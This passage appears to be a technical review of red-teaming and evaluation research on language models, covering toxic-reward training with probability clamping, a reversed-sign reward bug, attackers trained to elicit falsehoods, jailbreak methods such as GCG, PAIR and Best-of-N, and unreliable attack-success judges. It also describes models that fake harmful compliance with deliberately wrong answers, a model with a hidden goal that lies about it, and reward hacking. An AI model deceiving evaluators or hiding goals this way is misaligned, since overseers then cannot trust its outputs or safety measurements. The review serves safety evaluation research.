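### Repeated themes and ignored requests

The researchers ran the last two stages with and without their fix, which they call probability clamping. Without it, the model increasingly wrote about a narrow set of toxic themes that the reward model scored highly. In one published example, the prompt was a request for help breaking into a celebrity's online photo account. The original Llama3-8B refused. The unclamped model wrote about computer viruses instead, then repeated itself about phishing and encryption. The clamped model addressed the request.

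| | Without clamping | With clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| Diversity | 3.83 | 5.46 |
| Composite of toxicity and coherence | 2.81 | 3.00 |

The composite gives toxicity a weight of 0.7 and coherence a weight of 0.3. Working backward gives an average toxicity of about 2.81 without clamping and 2.90 with it, so about two-thirds of the gain in the composite came from coherence. The judge did not give the unclamped model a higher toxicity score, despite that model's fixation on toxic themes.

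Fang and colleagues describe the unclamped model's behavior as logical collapse, but its coherence score of 2.82 was still higher than those of the original model and the supervised model. Reinforcement learning therefore improved average coherence even without the fix, and the fix improved it further. Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking as requiring the true reward to fall below its starting level, so the coherence scores give no evidence of hacking in their sense. The looser sense of the term fits better, because the researchers wanted harmful answers to particular prompts and got toxic text about something else.

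The comparison with the original model is also hard to interpret because Fang and colleagues define coherence in two conflicting ways. They first define it as independent of toxicity, so a clear refusal should score well. Elsewhere they define it as logical consistency in carrying out the harmful request, which gives a model that politely refuses a low score however clearly it writes.

A more direct test for over-optimization would track the reward model's score and the judge's score over a single training run, as Gao and colleagues did with their proxy and gold scores. The published results compare only finished models and don't include the reward model's scores.

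The judge's toxicity scale may have encouraged the wandering. A reply that is extremely harmful in one way and harmless in the other three scores (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, while one that is moderately harmful in all four scores 3. The scale therefore favors mixing several harms over answering a request for one. If Llama3-70B applied the same scale when it ranked the training pairs, the reward model would have learned this preference too.

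### How the clamp works

The reward model gives each reply a score. For a pair of replies, let Δ*r* be the preferred reply's score minus the other's. The model's probability that the preferred reply is the better one is

$$P = \sigma(\Delta r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta r}}$$

so equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2.94 gives 95%. Training normally minimizes −log *P*, which pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − *P*. The push is strong when the model ranks a pair wrongly and fades as it becomes confident of the right answer.

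Fang and colleagues replaced *P* in this formula with a clamped version, which raises any value below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowers any value above 0.6 to 0.6. In pilot runs without the clamp, *P* had quickly risen above 0.95 for the preferred toxic replies. They argue that the reward model was reacting to toxic keywords, and that once it was nearly certain, the push became too weak to teach it subtler differences such as coherence. They say clamping keeps training in the range where the reward model can still learn.

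Their equations imply the opposite: the clamp ends learning from a pair much earlier than saturation would. *Torch.round() gradient*, a discussion on the forum for the machine-learning library PyTorch, explains that a clamp has a slope of 1 inside its limits and 0 outside them. Where the slope is 0, the model learns nothing. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, the push disappears as soon as the preferred reply leads by more than ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The ordinary loss would still have a push of 0.4 at that point.

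Clamping also stops the reward model from learning from its worst mistakes. If the model gives the preferred reply only a 10% chance of being better, the ordinary push is 0.9, but the clamped push is zero. Its scores for that pair can then improve only if training on other pairs happens to change them.

A different clamp would fit the researchers' explanation better, and Bai and colleagues had already used it in 2022, with the same range. Their feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing between two replies, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. They used these probabilities as labels to train the reward model. Limiting the labels to 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more. Without the limits, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

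Clamping the label to 0.6 changes the push to 0.6 − *P*. The table compares the three versions. A negative number means that training brings the two scores closer together.

| Probability *P* | Score lead Δ*r* | Ordinary loss | Clamped probability | Clamped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
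| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.35 |

Clamping labels, unlike clamping probabilities, corrects misranked pairs and actively reduces overconfidence. It is a form of label smoothing, a standard technique that replaces fully certain labels with less certain ones. *GRAM* (2025) reports that its own version of label smoothing raised a reward model's accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on one measure and from 82.1% to 83.6% on another.

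Fang and colleagues present clamping as their own contribution, and their equations clamp the reward model's prediction, not the label. Their appendix places the clamp only in reward-model training and gives no details of how the software computed the gradient. Programmers sometimes override a clamp's zero slope and treat it as 1, which would make the push *P*(1 − *P*) divided by the clamped probability, or about 0.08 at *P* = 0.95 and 0.02 at *P* = 0.99. This is slightly stronger than the ordinary push, but it still shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain. Under either reading of the equations, clamping does not keep the reward model learning from pairs it is already confident about.

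### Why clamping might help anyway

The reported improvement could still be real but have a different cause. The clamp may make the reward model concentrate on close calls. Suppose that 95 of 100 pairs are easy, with *P* at 0.95, and the other 5 are undecided, with *P* at 0.5. Under the ordinary loss, the easy pairs contribute a total push of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 and the undecided pairs contribute 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so most of the learning raises *P* on pairs that are already easy. With the clamp, the easy pairs contribute nothing. If toxic keywords settle the easy pairs and coherence settles the close ones, the clamped reward model would give relatively more weight to coherence.

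Another possibility is that clamping weakens the reward. In the formula given earlier for the ideal solution, a reward gap of Δ*r* multiplies the odds of the better-rated text by exp(Δ*r*/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, a gap of 2.94 multiplies the odds by about six trillion, but a gap of 0.405 multiplies them by only 58. Shrinking the gaps has the same effect as raising β, so the clamped run may have optimized its reward less strongly.

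This second explanation depends on how the researchers set β, an adaptive coefficient that changes during training. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues describe, β rises or falls until the model reaches a chosen distance from its starting point. If Fang and colleagues' coefficient worked the same way, β would have shrunk along with the rewards and canceled much of the effect.

The clamp also doesn't limit the scores that the finished reward model can give, because it only affects how the reward model learns. During reinforcement learning, the toxic model can therefore hack the reward by writing text that is unlike any of the ranked pairs but scores arbitrarily high. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to cap the reward for ordinary chatbots. The method subtracts the score of a reference reply from the new reply's score, then passes the difference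 through the same σ function, so the reward can never exceed 1. A difference of 3 gives a reward of 0.95 and a difference of 6 gives 0.998, so raising the score further adds almost nothing to the reward.

Fang and colleagues tested clamp ranges of 0.2 to 0.8, 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.4 to 0.6. If the software followed the equations, learning from a pair stopped at a lead of about 1.39, 0.85, or 0.41 respectively. They report that results improved consistently as the range narrowed. An even narrower range might have done better, but the improvement must end at some point because the reward model would learn nothing with a range of zero width.

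These tests show that the width matters, but not why. Useful comparisons would include an unclamped run with a heavier KL penalty, a run with a reward model whose training was stopped early, and a run with clamped labels. If the heavier penalty improved coherence as much as the clamp did, the clamp would be just another way of optimizing less.

### Coherence fell before reinforcement learning began

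Some of the incoherence arose during self-critique, independently of the reward model. The researchers also graded Llama3-8B's answers in each round of self-critique. Toxicity rose in every round. Coherence was 2.10 in the first round, peaked at 3.05 in the third, and fell in the fourth. Fang and colleagues attribute the low initial coherence to a conflict between the harmful instructions and the model's remaining safety training, and the later fall to a growing focus on toxic keywords at the expense of reasoning.

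The model's weights did not change during these rounds, and no reward model was involved. The model was instructed to be as harmful as possible, and a fourth round of following that instruction damaged the text. Bai and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when the goal was to reduce harm. Each revision of their chatbot's replies scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness, according to reward models trained on people's choices.

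The pattern across rounds also suggests how a reward model could have learned to overvalue toxic keywords. Toxicity and coherence rose together between the first and third rounds, so for most pairs of answers from those rounds, a reward model could pick the preferred one from its toxic language alone. Only in pairs that included a fourth-round answer would the more toxic answer often have been the less coherent one. Ranking more answers that are highly toxic but incoherent would supply the missing examples, which a clamp doesn't do.

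The researchers give two different accounts of which answers the model imitated in the supervised stage. In their step-by-step summary, they use the answers from the fourth and final round, but in their discussion of the rounds, they describe filtering for the answers that best balanced toxicity and coherence. If the summary is accurate, the supervised model learned from text that had already started to deteriorate.

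Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied the original version of the method, which trains for harmlessness, to Llama 3-8B, and the results point to the same weakness. The success rate of attacks on the model fell from 71% to 42%, but the model began repeating the same polite closing at the end of its replies. Zhang traced this to the self-revised answers, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. Zhang used a training method that needs no separate reward model, so an overconfident one could not have been the cause.

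In a later student project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang had another model clean the self-revised answers before training. The training curves then looked stable, though Zhang had not yet measured how often the finished model repeated itself.

Faulty revisions cannot explain why the clamped toxic model did better than the unclamped one, because both started from the same supervised model. They may explain why that supervised model was less coherent than both. They also make it less likely that training toward harm specifically causes repetition. Bai and colleagues' much larger model, when overtrained to be harmless, added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetition and exaggerated style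 as common signs of reward hacking in ordinary chatbots.

### The same model ranked the training pairs and graded the results

As in several of the earlier studies, the same judge scored the model during training and evaluation, so a high score shows only that the toxic model learned to produce text that Llama3-70B rates highly.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related bias, in which a judge overrates a model trained on data written by a model related to the judge. Here the judge and the model that wrote the data both belong to the Llama 3 family. The bias affects both the clamped and unclamped models, but it may not cancel out. If clamping helped the reward model learn Llama3-70B's preferences more accurately, it would also have helped it learn the judge's mistakes more accurately. Rescoring the same replies with an unrelated judge, as Kwon and colleagues did for their attackers,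 would be a simple check.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's blind spots could carry over into the data. They asked human experts to check a small sample, and report that the experts' assessments followed the same trends as the automatic scores. However, they don't give the number of experts or replies, any scores from the check, or the rate of agreement. Their description of the check mostly covers consent, payment and protecting the experts from distressing material. The check offers some reassurance that the clamped model's replies were usable, but it cannot confirm a difference of 0.42 points in coherence.

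A more basic problem is that the reported diversity scores, 3.83 and 5.46, don't fit the definition in the appendix. It defines diversity as the average of three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1: differences in meaning, differences in wording, and the judge's opinion of how much the harmful strategies vary. That average can't exceed 1. The main text defines diversity by similarity of meaning alone, which would not produce such scores either. The researchers may have multiplied the scores by 10. If so, the 43% increase would still hold, but it would be unclear which kind of variety had increased.

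The experiments used one model family at one size, and the published scores do not include any measure of variation between runs. Fang and colleagues also did not systematically test whether safety training on the toxic data makes a model safer, although the method is meant to supply data for such training. If a dataset consists mostly of variations on viruses and phishing, a safeguard could perform well on it by learning to recognize just those two themes.

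### OpenAI's accident with a reversed sign

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People read four continuations and picked the best, and a reward model learned from their choices. The researchers told the raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive.

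While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the continuations people would have liked least. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The team was asleep at the time and discovered the problem after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the raters should have had a way to stop the process, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt an assembly line.

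They found it remarkable that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and the KL penalty accounts for this. For a continuation *y* of a passage *x*, the intended reward was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and ρ is the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, written for a single continuation.

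Reversing the sign of this whole expression gives

$$-r(x,y) + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

which rewards the model both for bad text and for moving away from ordinary language. Ziegler and colleagues say that such a mistake would usually produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. They don't write out the arithmetic, but the outcome makes sense if the two reversals canceled for that term:

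$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The model then earned reward for the worst-rated text while still paying a penalty for unnatural language. The ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \rho(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(-r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which is the mirror image of the intended one. If correct training would have made one continuation 50 times as likely relative to another, the reversed training makes it 50 times less likely. In both cases the starting model supplies the fluent language.

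In another experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 without the penalty, using a classifier's score for positive reviews as the reward. The model instead produced strings of repeated words.

Training on a reversed reward is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The bug created a harmful goal, and training succeeded at that goal. The reward model correctly gave the output a low score, since people would have rejected it. Text of this kind had presumably lost nearly every comparison it appeared in, which would make it easy for the reward model to recognize as bad.

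Many kinds of text are unhappy or offensive, but the model wrote only one. It also abandoned the subject of the opening passage, although Ziegler and colleagues had relied on the KL penalty to keep continuations on topic.

The penalty could not prevent this. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of text with probability *q*. A model that writes only that kind of text, in the same relative proportions as the starting model, has a KL divergence of −ln *q* from it. In the normal sentiment runs, the researchers let the model reach a divergence of 10. At that distance, it could write only a kind of text that the starting model would produce about once in 22,000 (*e*¹⁰) attempts. The text would remain as fluent as the starting model's, but it could be on the same subject every time.

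The toxic Llama model may have had even less protection. In Fang and colleagues' equation for reinforcement learning, the KL term measures the distance from the model just before the latest update, not from a fixed starting model. Such a penalty discourages large steps but does not limit how far the model can drift over many small ones. With three passes through 8,000 prompts in batches of 32, training would have taken about 750 steps. If a bell curve's average moves by the same amount at each step, the divergence from its starting point grows with the square of the number of steps. A divergence of 0.0001 per step would then grow to about 56 after 750 steps, more than five times what Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

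The equation may be a simplified description of software that used a fixed starting model. If the equation is accurate, nothing kept the unclamped model close to ordinary language or to the subject of the prompt as training went on. A conventional KL penalty might then have prevented some of the drift that Fang and colleagues attribute to an overconfident reward model.

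## Falsehood and deception as the target

A judge can usually recognize an insult from the text alone. Recognizing a false statement also requires the facts, and recognizing deception requires information about what the speaker believes, since someone who sincerely repeats a mistake isn't lying. A judge without this information can only go by the wording, and an attacker can learn which wording it flags.

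*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a model with a hidden goal that was active for users on an enterprise plan and inactive for users on a free plan. The model denied having the goal in both cases. The same denial was true on the free plan but a lie on the enterprise plan, because there the model's written reasoning mentioned the goal and an instruction to deny it. A judge that reads only the question and the answer can't tell these cases apart, so it can't reward only the lie.

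### A judge built from human labels

Most of the attackers described so far trained against a judge that already existed. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, considered this unrealistic. They also pointed out that developers who already have a good classifier for harmful text can simply use it to filter the target's output. They started without one and set out to make GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, produce false statements. The title names their three steps:

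1. **Explore.** They asked GPT-3 for facts with short prompts such as "A weird fact:". They discarded the 15% of results that least resembled factual claims, along with sentences that failed simple tests, such as those containing numbers or pronouns. They grouped the results by embedding and drew equally from each group, so that common kinds of statement would not dominate.
2. **Establish.** Paid workers labeled 20,000 of these statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. Two people labeled each statement. The researchers trained five classifiers on the labels and used them together as the judge.
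3. **Exploit.** Reinforcement learning trained a smaller model, GPT-2-large, to write openings for GPT-3 to continue. The reward was the judge's confidence that the continuation was false, plus a bonus for distance between the embeddings of prompts in the same batch.

The labeled statements form a dataset called CommonClaim. Its common-knowledge standard made labeling easier, but the labels don't always match the truth. For example, the workers marked as true a claim that camels store water in their humps, because many people believe it. The standard also directed the search toward obvious falsehoods, which are the least likely to mislead anyone.

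The workers labeled 60% of the statements true, 22% false and 18% neither. The third category was meant for opinions, vague remarks and obscure facts, but the researchers also used it when one worker chose "true" and the other "false", which happened with 11.7% of all statements. Nearly two-thirds of the "neither" examples were therefore disagreements between workers.

The classifiers correctly identified 90% of true statements, 44% of false ones and 19% of "neither" ones in data held back from training, so they missed more than half of the falsehoods they were supposed to reward. Casper and colleagues argue that accuracy matters less than whether the judge provides a useful reward. A weak judge can still reward the intended behavior on average if its mistakes are random, but training an attacker against it tends to find systematic mistakes.

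### Did the attacker find falsehoods?

The judge classified as false 30% of the original statements and 74% of the text that the trained attackers got from GPT-3. In both training runs, the attacker wrote mainly about American politics and often mentioned Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia.

Some of the published continuations resemble political misinformation, but few are complete statements. Many break off mid-sentence or run into scraps of website text. The workers' instructions put incomplete sentences under "neither", so by the study's own standard many of these successes should not have counted. The judge was also worst at recognizing the "neither" category.

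Casper and colleagues checked whether the judge had simply been trained on many false statements about politics, and found that it had not. Among the training statements labeled false, none mentioned Republicans, one mentioned Democrats, one mentioned Obama, and one was about Russia and politics. They conclude that the judge had generalized, correctly classifying many of GPT-3's political continuations as false.

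The count is equally consistent with the judge having overrated political text because it had so few examples to learn from, in which case the attacker would have gained by writing more of it. The check also doesn't cover political statements labeled true. If there were hardly any, the classifier could have learned to associate politics with falsehood from a few examples.

The figures from ordinary statements are another reason for caution. Of every 100 statements, the workers labeled 22 false and the judge flagged 30. If the judge recognized 44% of the false statements across the whole set, it caught about 10, so only about a third of those it flagged were false by the workers' standard. The true share was probably higher because the judge had trained on many of these statements, but it would not have had that advantage with new political text.

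Having the workers label some of the elicited text would have largely settled the question, as would testing whether the judge also classified true sentences about Republicans and Russia as false. The study reports neither test, and the 74% comes from the same classifiers that supplied the reward. The attacker found a topic that the judge associates with falsehood, but the share of its successes that were actually false is unknown.

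### Two judges that failed more clearly

For comparison, the researchers trained one judge on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labeled true or false, and another on the CommonClaim statements after ChatGPT had relabeled them.

| Source of the judge's labels | False statements recognized | Original statements called false | Elicited text called false | What the attacker elicited |
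|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (CommonClaim) | 44% | 30% | 74% | Political text |
| ChatGPT | 63% | 17% | 76% | Toxic text and code-like nonsense |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% | Toxic text and descriptions of violence |

The text elicited with CREAK and with ChatGPT's labels showed no apparent tendency to be false, and much of it made no factual claim. The judge with the highest measured success rate had therefore produced one of the clearest failures. The accuracy figures in the second column would also have been a poor guide, because the two judges that did better on ordinary statements were easier to exploit. Those figures aren't strictly comparable, though, since each judge was tested against its own kind of label.

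Casper and colleagues give much of the credit to the "neither" label. A judge trained on CREAK has to label every text true or false, even a string of insults. This is a sensible explanation for CREAK's failure, but the ChatGPT experiment weakens the case that it applies generally. ChatGPT labeled 38% of the statements "neither", and the judge trained on its labels recognized 58% of that category, compared with 19% for the judge trained on human labels, yet the attacker still fooled it with nonsense. Casper and colleagues conclude that the human labels were essential, though with so few runs some of the difference could be luck.

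The training data for all three judges consisted mostly of well-formed sentences, with little profanity or computer code, because CREAK consists of factual claims and the filtering in the first step had removed most other text from CommonClaim. Adding profanity and code to the data, labeled "neither", might have closed the loopholes, at least until the attacker found others.

The researchers also removed the bonus for variety. The attacker then wrote exactly the same prompt, a garbled string of repeated names, 61 times out of 100. This is mode collapse, as in the DeepMind study, but a parallel experiment shows that collapse doesn't require a successful attack. There, the attacker tried to draw toxic text from GPT-2-xl, and a separate toxicity classifier measured its success. With the bonus, the share of toxic replies rose from under 1% to 31%. Without it, the prompts consisted almost entirely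 of the words "would" and "you", and none of the replies was toxic. The classifier that supplied the reward may have wrongly scored these replies as toxic, or the attacker may never have found a prompt that earned much reward.

### Targets that pretend to comply

Casper and colleagues wanted the target model to make false statements. When researchers instead ask a target for dangerous information, a false answer is a failed attack, but judges often count it as a success. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models will answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong or useless.

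*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* first reports a forced-choice test of more than 80 models. Each model was told that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once for a given request. It could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a fake answer, and the instructions included an example of each. The model first reasoned in writing, then named its choice and replied. This test separates a model's willingness to fake an answer from its skill at doing so. Many models preferred to fake, but closely related models differed sharply. Grok-3 rarely chose to fake, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. More capable models were not clearly more willing (the correlation was 0.21 across 41 models, which could easily be chance), and the researchers found no other convincing cause.

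To test whether judges could spot the fakes, they told models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws, removed any refusals, and gave the rest to eight judges, including Llama Guard and HarmBench's classifier. The fakes fooled all eight to some degree, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Llama Guard did best, but only because it also misses many replies that really are harmful. Even judges designed to rate an answer's usefulness separately from whether it complies with the request could not reliably tell fakes from real answers.

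Fake help can greatly inflate an attack success rate. Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives real help with 10. Another refuses 35, gives fake help with 60 and gives real help with 5. If the judge can't detect fake help, the measured success rates are 10% and 65%, although the second model gave half as much real help.

The experiments show that models will fake when offered the option and that judges miss it. They don't measure how often models fake under an ordinary attack, or how often this distorts published results, because the instructions in the forced choice suggested faking and the fakes in the judging test were written on request.

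In one experiment, researchers instructed a target model, Qwen3-32B, to give fake answers and attacked it with nanoGCG, an algorithm that optimizes a string of text to make a harmful reply more likely. The algorithm found strings that produced replies HarmBench's classifier counted as harmful, but the researchers' own detector classified 96% of those replies as fake. Like the plain refusals that the classifier misread in Lee and colleagues' study, these fakes were false successes, but they were designed to mislead whoever read them.

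### Checking what the target knew

A wrong answer is deceptive only if the model could have given the right one. Chemistry instructions are a poor test of this, because most people and many models can't check them. Panfilov and colleagues instead used two sets of problems from *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), both made by rewording harmless mathematics problems. EvilMath problems have a dangerous or unethical subject, while UnicornMath problems have a subject such as magical potions. The answers to both are easy to check. If a model solves the potion version of a problem but gets the dangerous version wrong, it probably could have solved both. The dangerous wording could still have distracted the model, so this is good evidence of deception but not proof.

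The researchers' detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. They trained it on examples in which a model followed instructions to be honest or dishonest about the same fact. On three models with about 32 billion parameters each, it flagged more than 99% of the fake harmful answers and at most 4.8% of replies to ordinary requests.

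The mathematics problems were harder for the probe, which reached an F1 score above 0.75 on large models and failed on small ones. (F1 combines precision with the share of deceptive answers caught, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers also shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction. Without a shift, about 52% of the relevant EvilMath answers were newly wrong. Shifting the activations one way lowered this to 5%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 96%. So the probe's direction affects whether the model answers correctly and does not just track harmful-sounding text.

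An alternative is to have a judge read the target's written reasoning. GPT-5 did this about as well as the probe on EvilMath, with an average F1 of 0.47 compared with 0.49, because models often write down that they intend to deceive. Neither method is dependable enough to settle individual cases. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, whose approach Panfilov and colleagues followed, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies with a 1% false-alarm rate, but considered this insufficient as a robust defense.

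Missing expertise can't be the judges' only problem, because they also mistake nonsense for harmful content when no special knowledge is needed to recognize it. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) show a chatbot cheerfully agreeing to explain how to write hate mail and then listing impossible steps, such as finding invisible stamps. Four standard judges labeled the reply harmful, but a human did not. The judges probably based their labels on the request and the willing tone.

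Pandey and colleagues used this weakness. They collected 5,000 such replies, which they call honeypots, and trained three models to prefer them to real harmful answers when an attack gets past the models' defenses. On average, attacks succeeded less often, and the remaining harmful-looking replies were less useful.

Similar replies can appear when nobody asks for them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to avoid the internal signs of harmful compliance. These models rarely learned to refuse outright, and instead changed the subject, produced broken text, or appeared to comply without giving usable instructions. An attacker trained against such a model could be rewarded for eliciting many replies that would be useless to a criminal. In separate runs that trained models against signs of dishonesty, the replies stayed coherent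 and became more honest, so this kind of training does not always produce broken text.

### Rewarding a model for wrong answers

Other researchers have trained models to give wrong answers, much as Fang and colleagues trained one to be toxic. Most of this work trains the model to imitate prepared answers, and there is little evidence on training with rewards. The clearest case is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini on requests for code and for health, legal and car-repair advice. Another model, o1, graded the answers and gave more reward for more vulnerable code or more inaccurate advice. The researchers repeated the runs with a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training.

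Every run eventually earned close to the maximum reward except the health run on the ordinary o3-mini, which collapsed and never scored highly. The models also became malicious on unrelated questions, which was the main subject of the study. This effect was stronger in models without safety training.

Later versions of the models were less coherent, so the researchers reported results from the last version with acceptable coherence. They sorted the bad replies into four kinds: garbled text, off-topic answers, refusals, and satirical or absurd answers. A typical off-topic reply was computer code in answer to a question about hangovers. These examples come from the general questions that tested for malice, not from the tasks that earned the reward. They therefore show that the training damaged the models more widely, but not that the models had found a way to exploit the grader, even though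 the replies resemble the degeneration seen in other attackers.

The "satirical or absurd" replies raise the question of whether such training favors obvious errors over subtle ones. Wang and colleagues compared the two only through imitation, by training GPT-4o on answers that were either cartoonishly wrong or wrong in a plausible, technical way. Both kinds made the model malicious, but the subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect, and the obvious errors led to more absurd replies. They don't report which kind of error training with the reward produced.

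There is reason to expect the model to make obvious errors. Suppose a grader recognizes 98% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones, and gives a reward of 1 for each error it recognizes. In the formula for the ideal solution, with β = 0.1, the difference of 0.28 in average reward multiplies the ratio of obvious to subtle errors by about 16. These numbers are invented, but any grader that overlooks subtle errors favors obvious ones. The effect is probably stronger with a grader that gives higher scores for greater inaccuracy, as o1 did. This is not a problem if the researchers only want wrong answers, but it is if they want to study deception, because the model has earned its reward with errors that few people would believe.

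After training, the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This also suggests that deception was not the target, because a character who openly recommends robbing a bank is harmful but hardly deceptive.

Two studies that trained models to imitate false answers got different results on how much this changes their other behavior. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante et al., 2026) found that models trained to deceive were also more likely to produce toxic text, but its results were mixed on whether the deception lasted through a conversation. The forum post *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually had nearly the same effects on other behavior as training on true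 reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted the models' knowledge led to little dishonesty elsewhere. A model can evidently learn to produce falsehoods without becoming generally deceptive, so a high score for wrong answers is weak evidence of general deception.

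## What human labels reveal about attack success rates

Few of the studies described so far asked people to check more than a small sample of the replies that a judge had counted as harmful. In 2026, two teams looked more closely at how researchers count successes for jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. One team compared several judges with 6,642 human labels, and the other scored eight attacks in three ways. Both used versions of StrongREJECT, a 2024 scoring method designed to keep useless replies from counting as successes.

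### Replies that comply without helping

One early jailbreak translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and its developers reported that it worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this result but got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. An empty jailbreak like this gets past the model's refusal but produces nothing useful. Many earlier judges counted it as a success because they checked only whether the model had refused.

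StrongREJECT has a language model read the request and the reply. The language model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a willing reply with the lowest rating on both scales. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for how convincing it is scores (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5.

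To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five paid workers rate 1,361 replies and compared the median ratings with those of nine automatic judges, all on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48, a widely used GPT-4 prompt overrated them by 0.21, and OpenAI's moderation tool underrated them by 0.16. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were each off by about 0.01.

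The study also suggests why empty jailbreaks are common. The attacks that did most to stop safety-trained models from refusing also tended to make models less capable. They lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions and the quality of answers from a model that had no safety training and would have answered anyway. An attacker rewarded only for preventing refusals isn't penalized for this damage.

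The formula still rewards answers for being convincing, whether or not they are correct. Some targets give plausible fake answers, which can earn the maximum score.

### An audit of 6,642 flagged replies

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and used them to attack four open models with between one billion and 32 billion parameters. They chose five attacks:

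- **Direct prompting** sends the unchanged request repeatedly.
- **GCG** searches for a string of text that makes the target more likely to begin a compliant answer.
- **PAIR** has a second language model revise the request after seeing the target's replies.
- **Best-of-N** sends many randomly altered copies of the request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.
- **GCG-REINFORCE** works like GCG but uses a judge's score for the target's replies to guide the search.

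The researchers ran every reply through a small version of StrongREJECT and had people label only the replies it flagged, expecting nearly all the others to be harmless. The labelers rated the model's willingness to comply in each reply from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Instructions that would fail in practice could therefore still count as harmful.

Even by this lenient standard, only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, so it was wrong about nearly four in five. The paper swaps its percentages and gives 78%, but its counts fit its remark that ratings became rarer toward the harmful end of the scale.

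The researchers then tested four other judges: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They used 2,746 of the labeled replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to one passage of the paper and 53% according to another. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged about 45% of the replies that direct prompting drew from Llama-3.1-8B and about 58% of those from the largest Gemma model.

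These figures cover only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, rightly or wrongly, so the judges could still be better than a coin flip in general. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag every reply in the test and score exactly 50%, however accurate it was on other replies. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies and StrongREJECT flags 500. A judge that classifies 53% of those 500 and 99% of the rest correctly has an overall accuracy of 97%. Earlier studies could therefore have been correct to report high accuracy, even if the same judges did badly on the small set of replies that determines the attack success rate.

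The audit also can't show how much harm, if any, the judges missed, because nobody labeled the replies that StrongREJECT didn't flag.

### Attacks that use the judge while searching

Schwinn and colleagues expected more false successes from attacks that involve a judge. GCG-REINFORCE optimizes a judge's score directly, much as the trained attackers in earlier cases did. Best-of-N doesn't learn from the judge, but it samples so many replies that the judge will probably mislabel one eventually. They class the other three attacks as independent of the judge, although they also describe one of these, PAIR, as using a judge's feedback.

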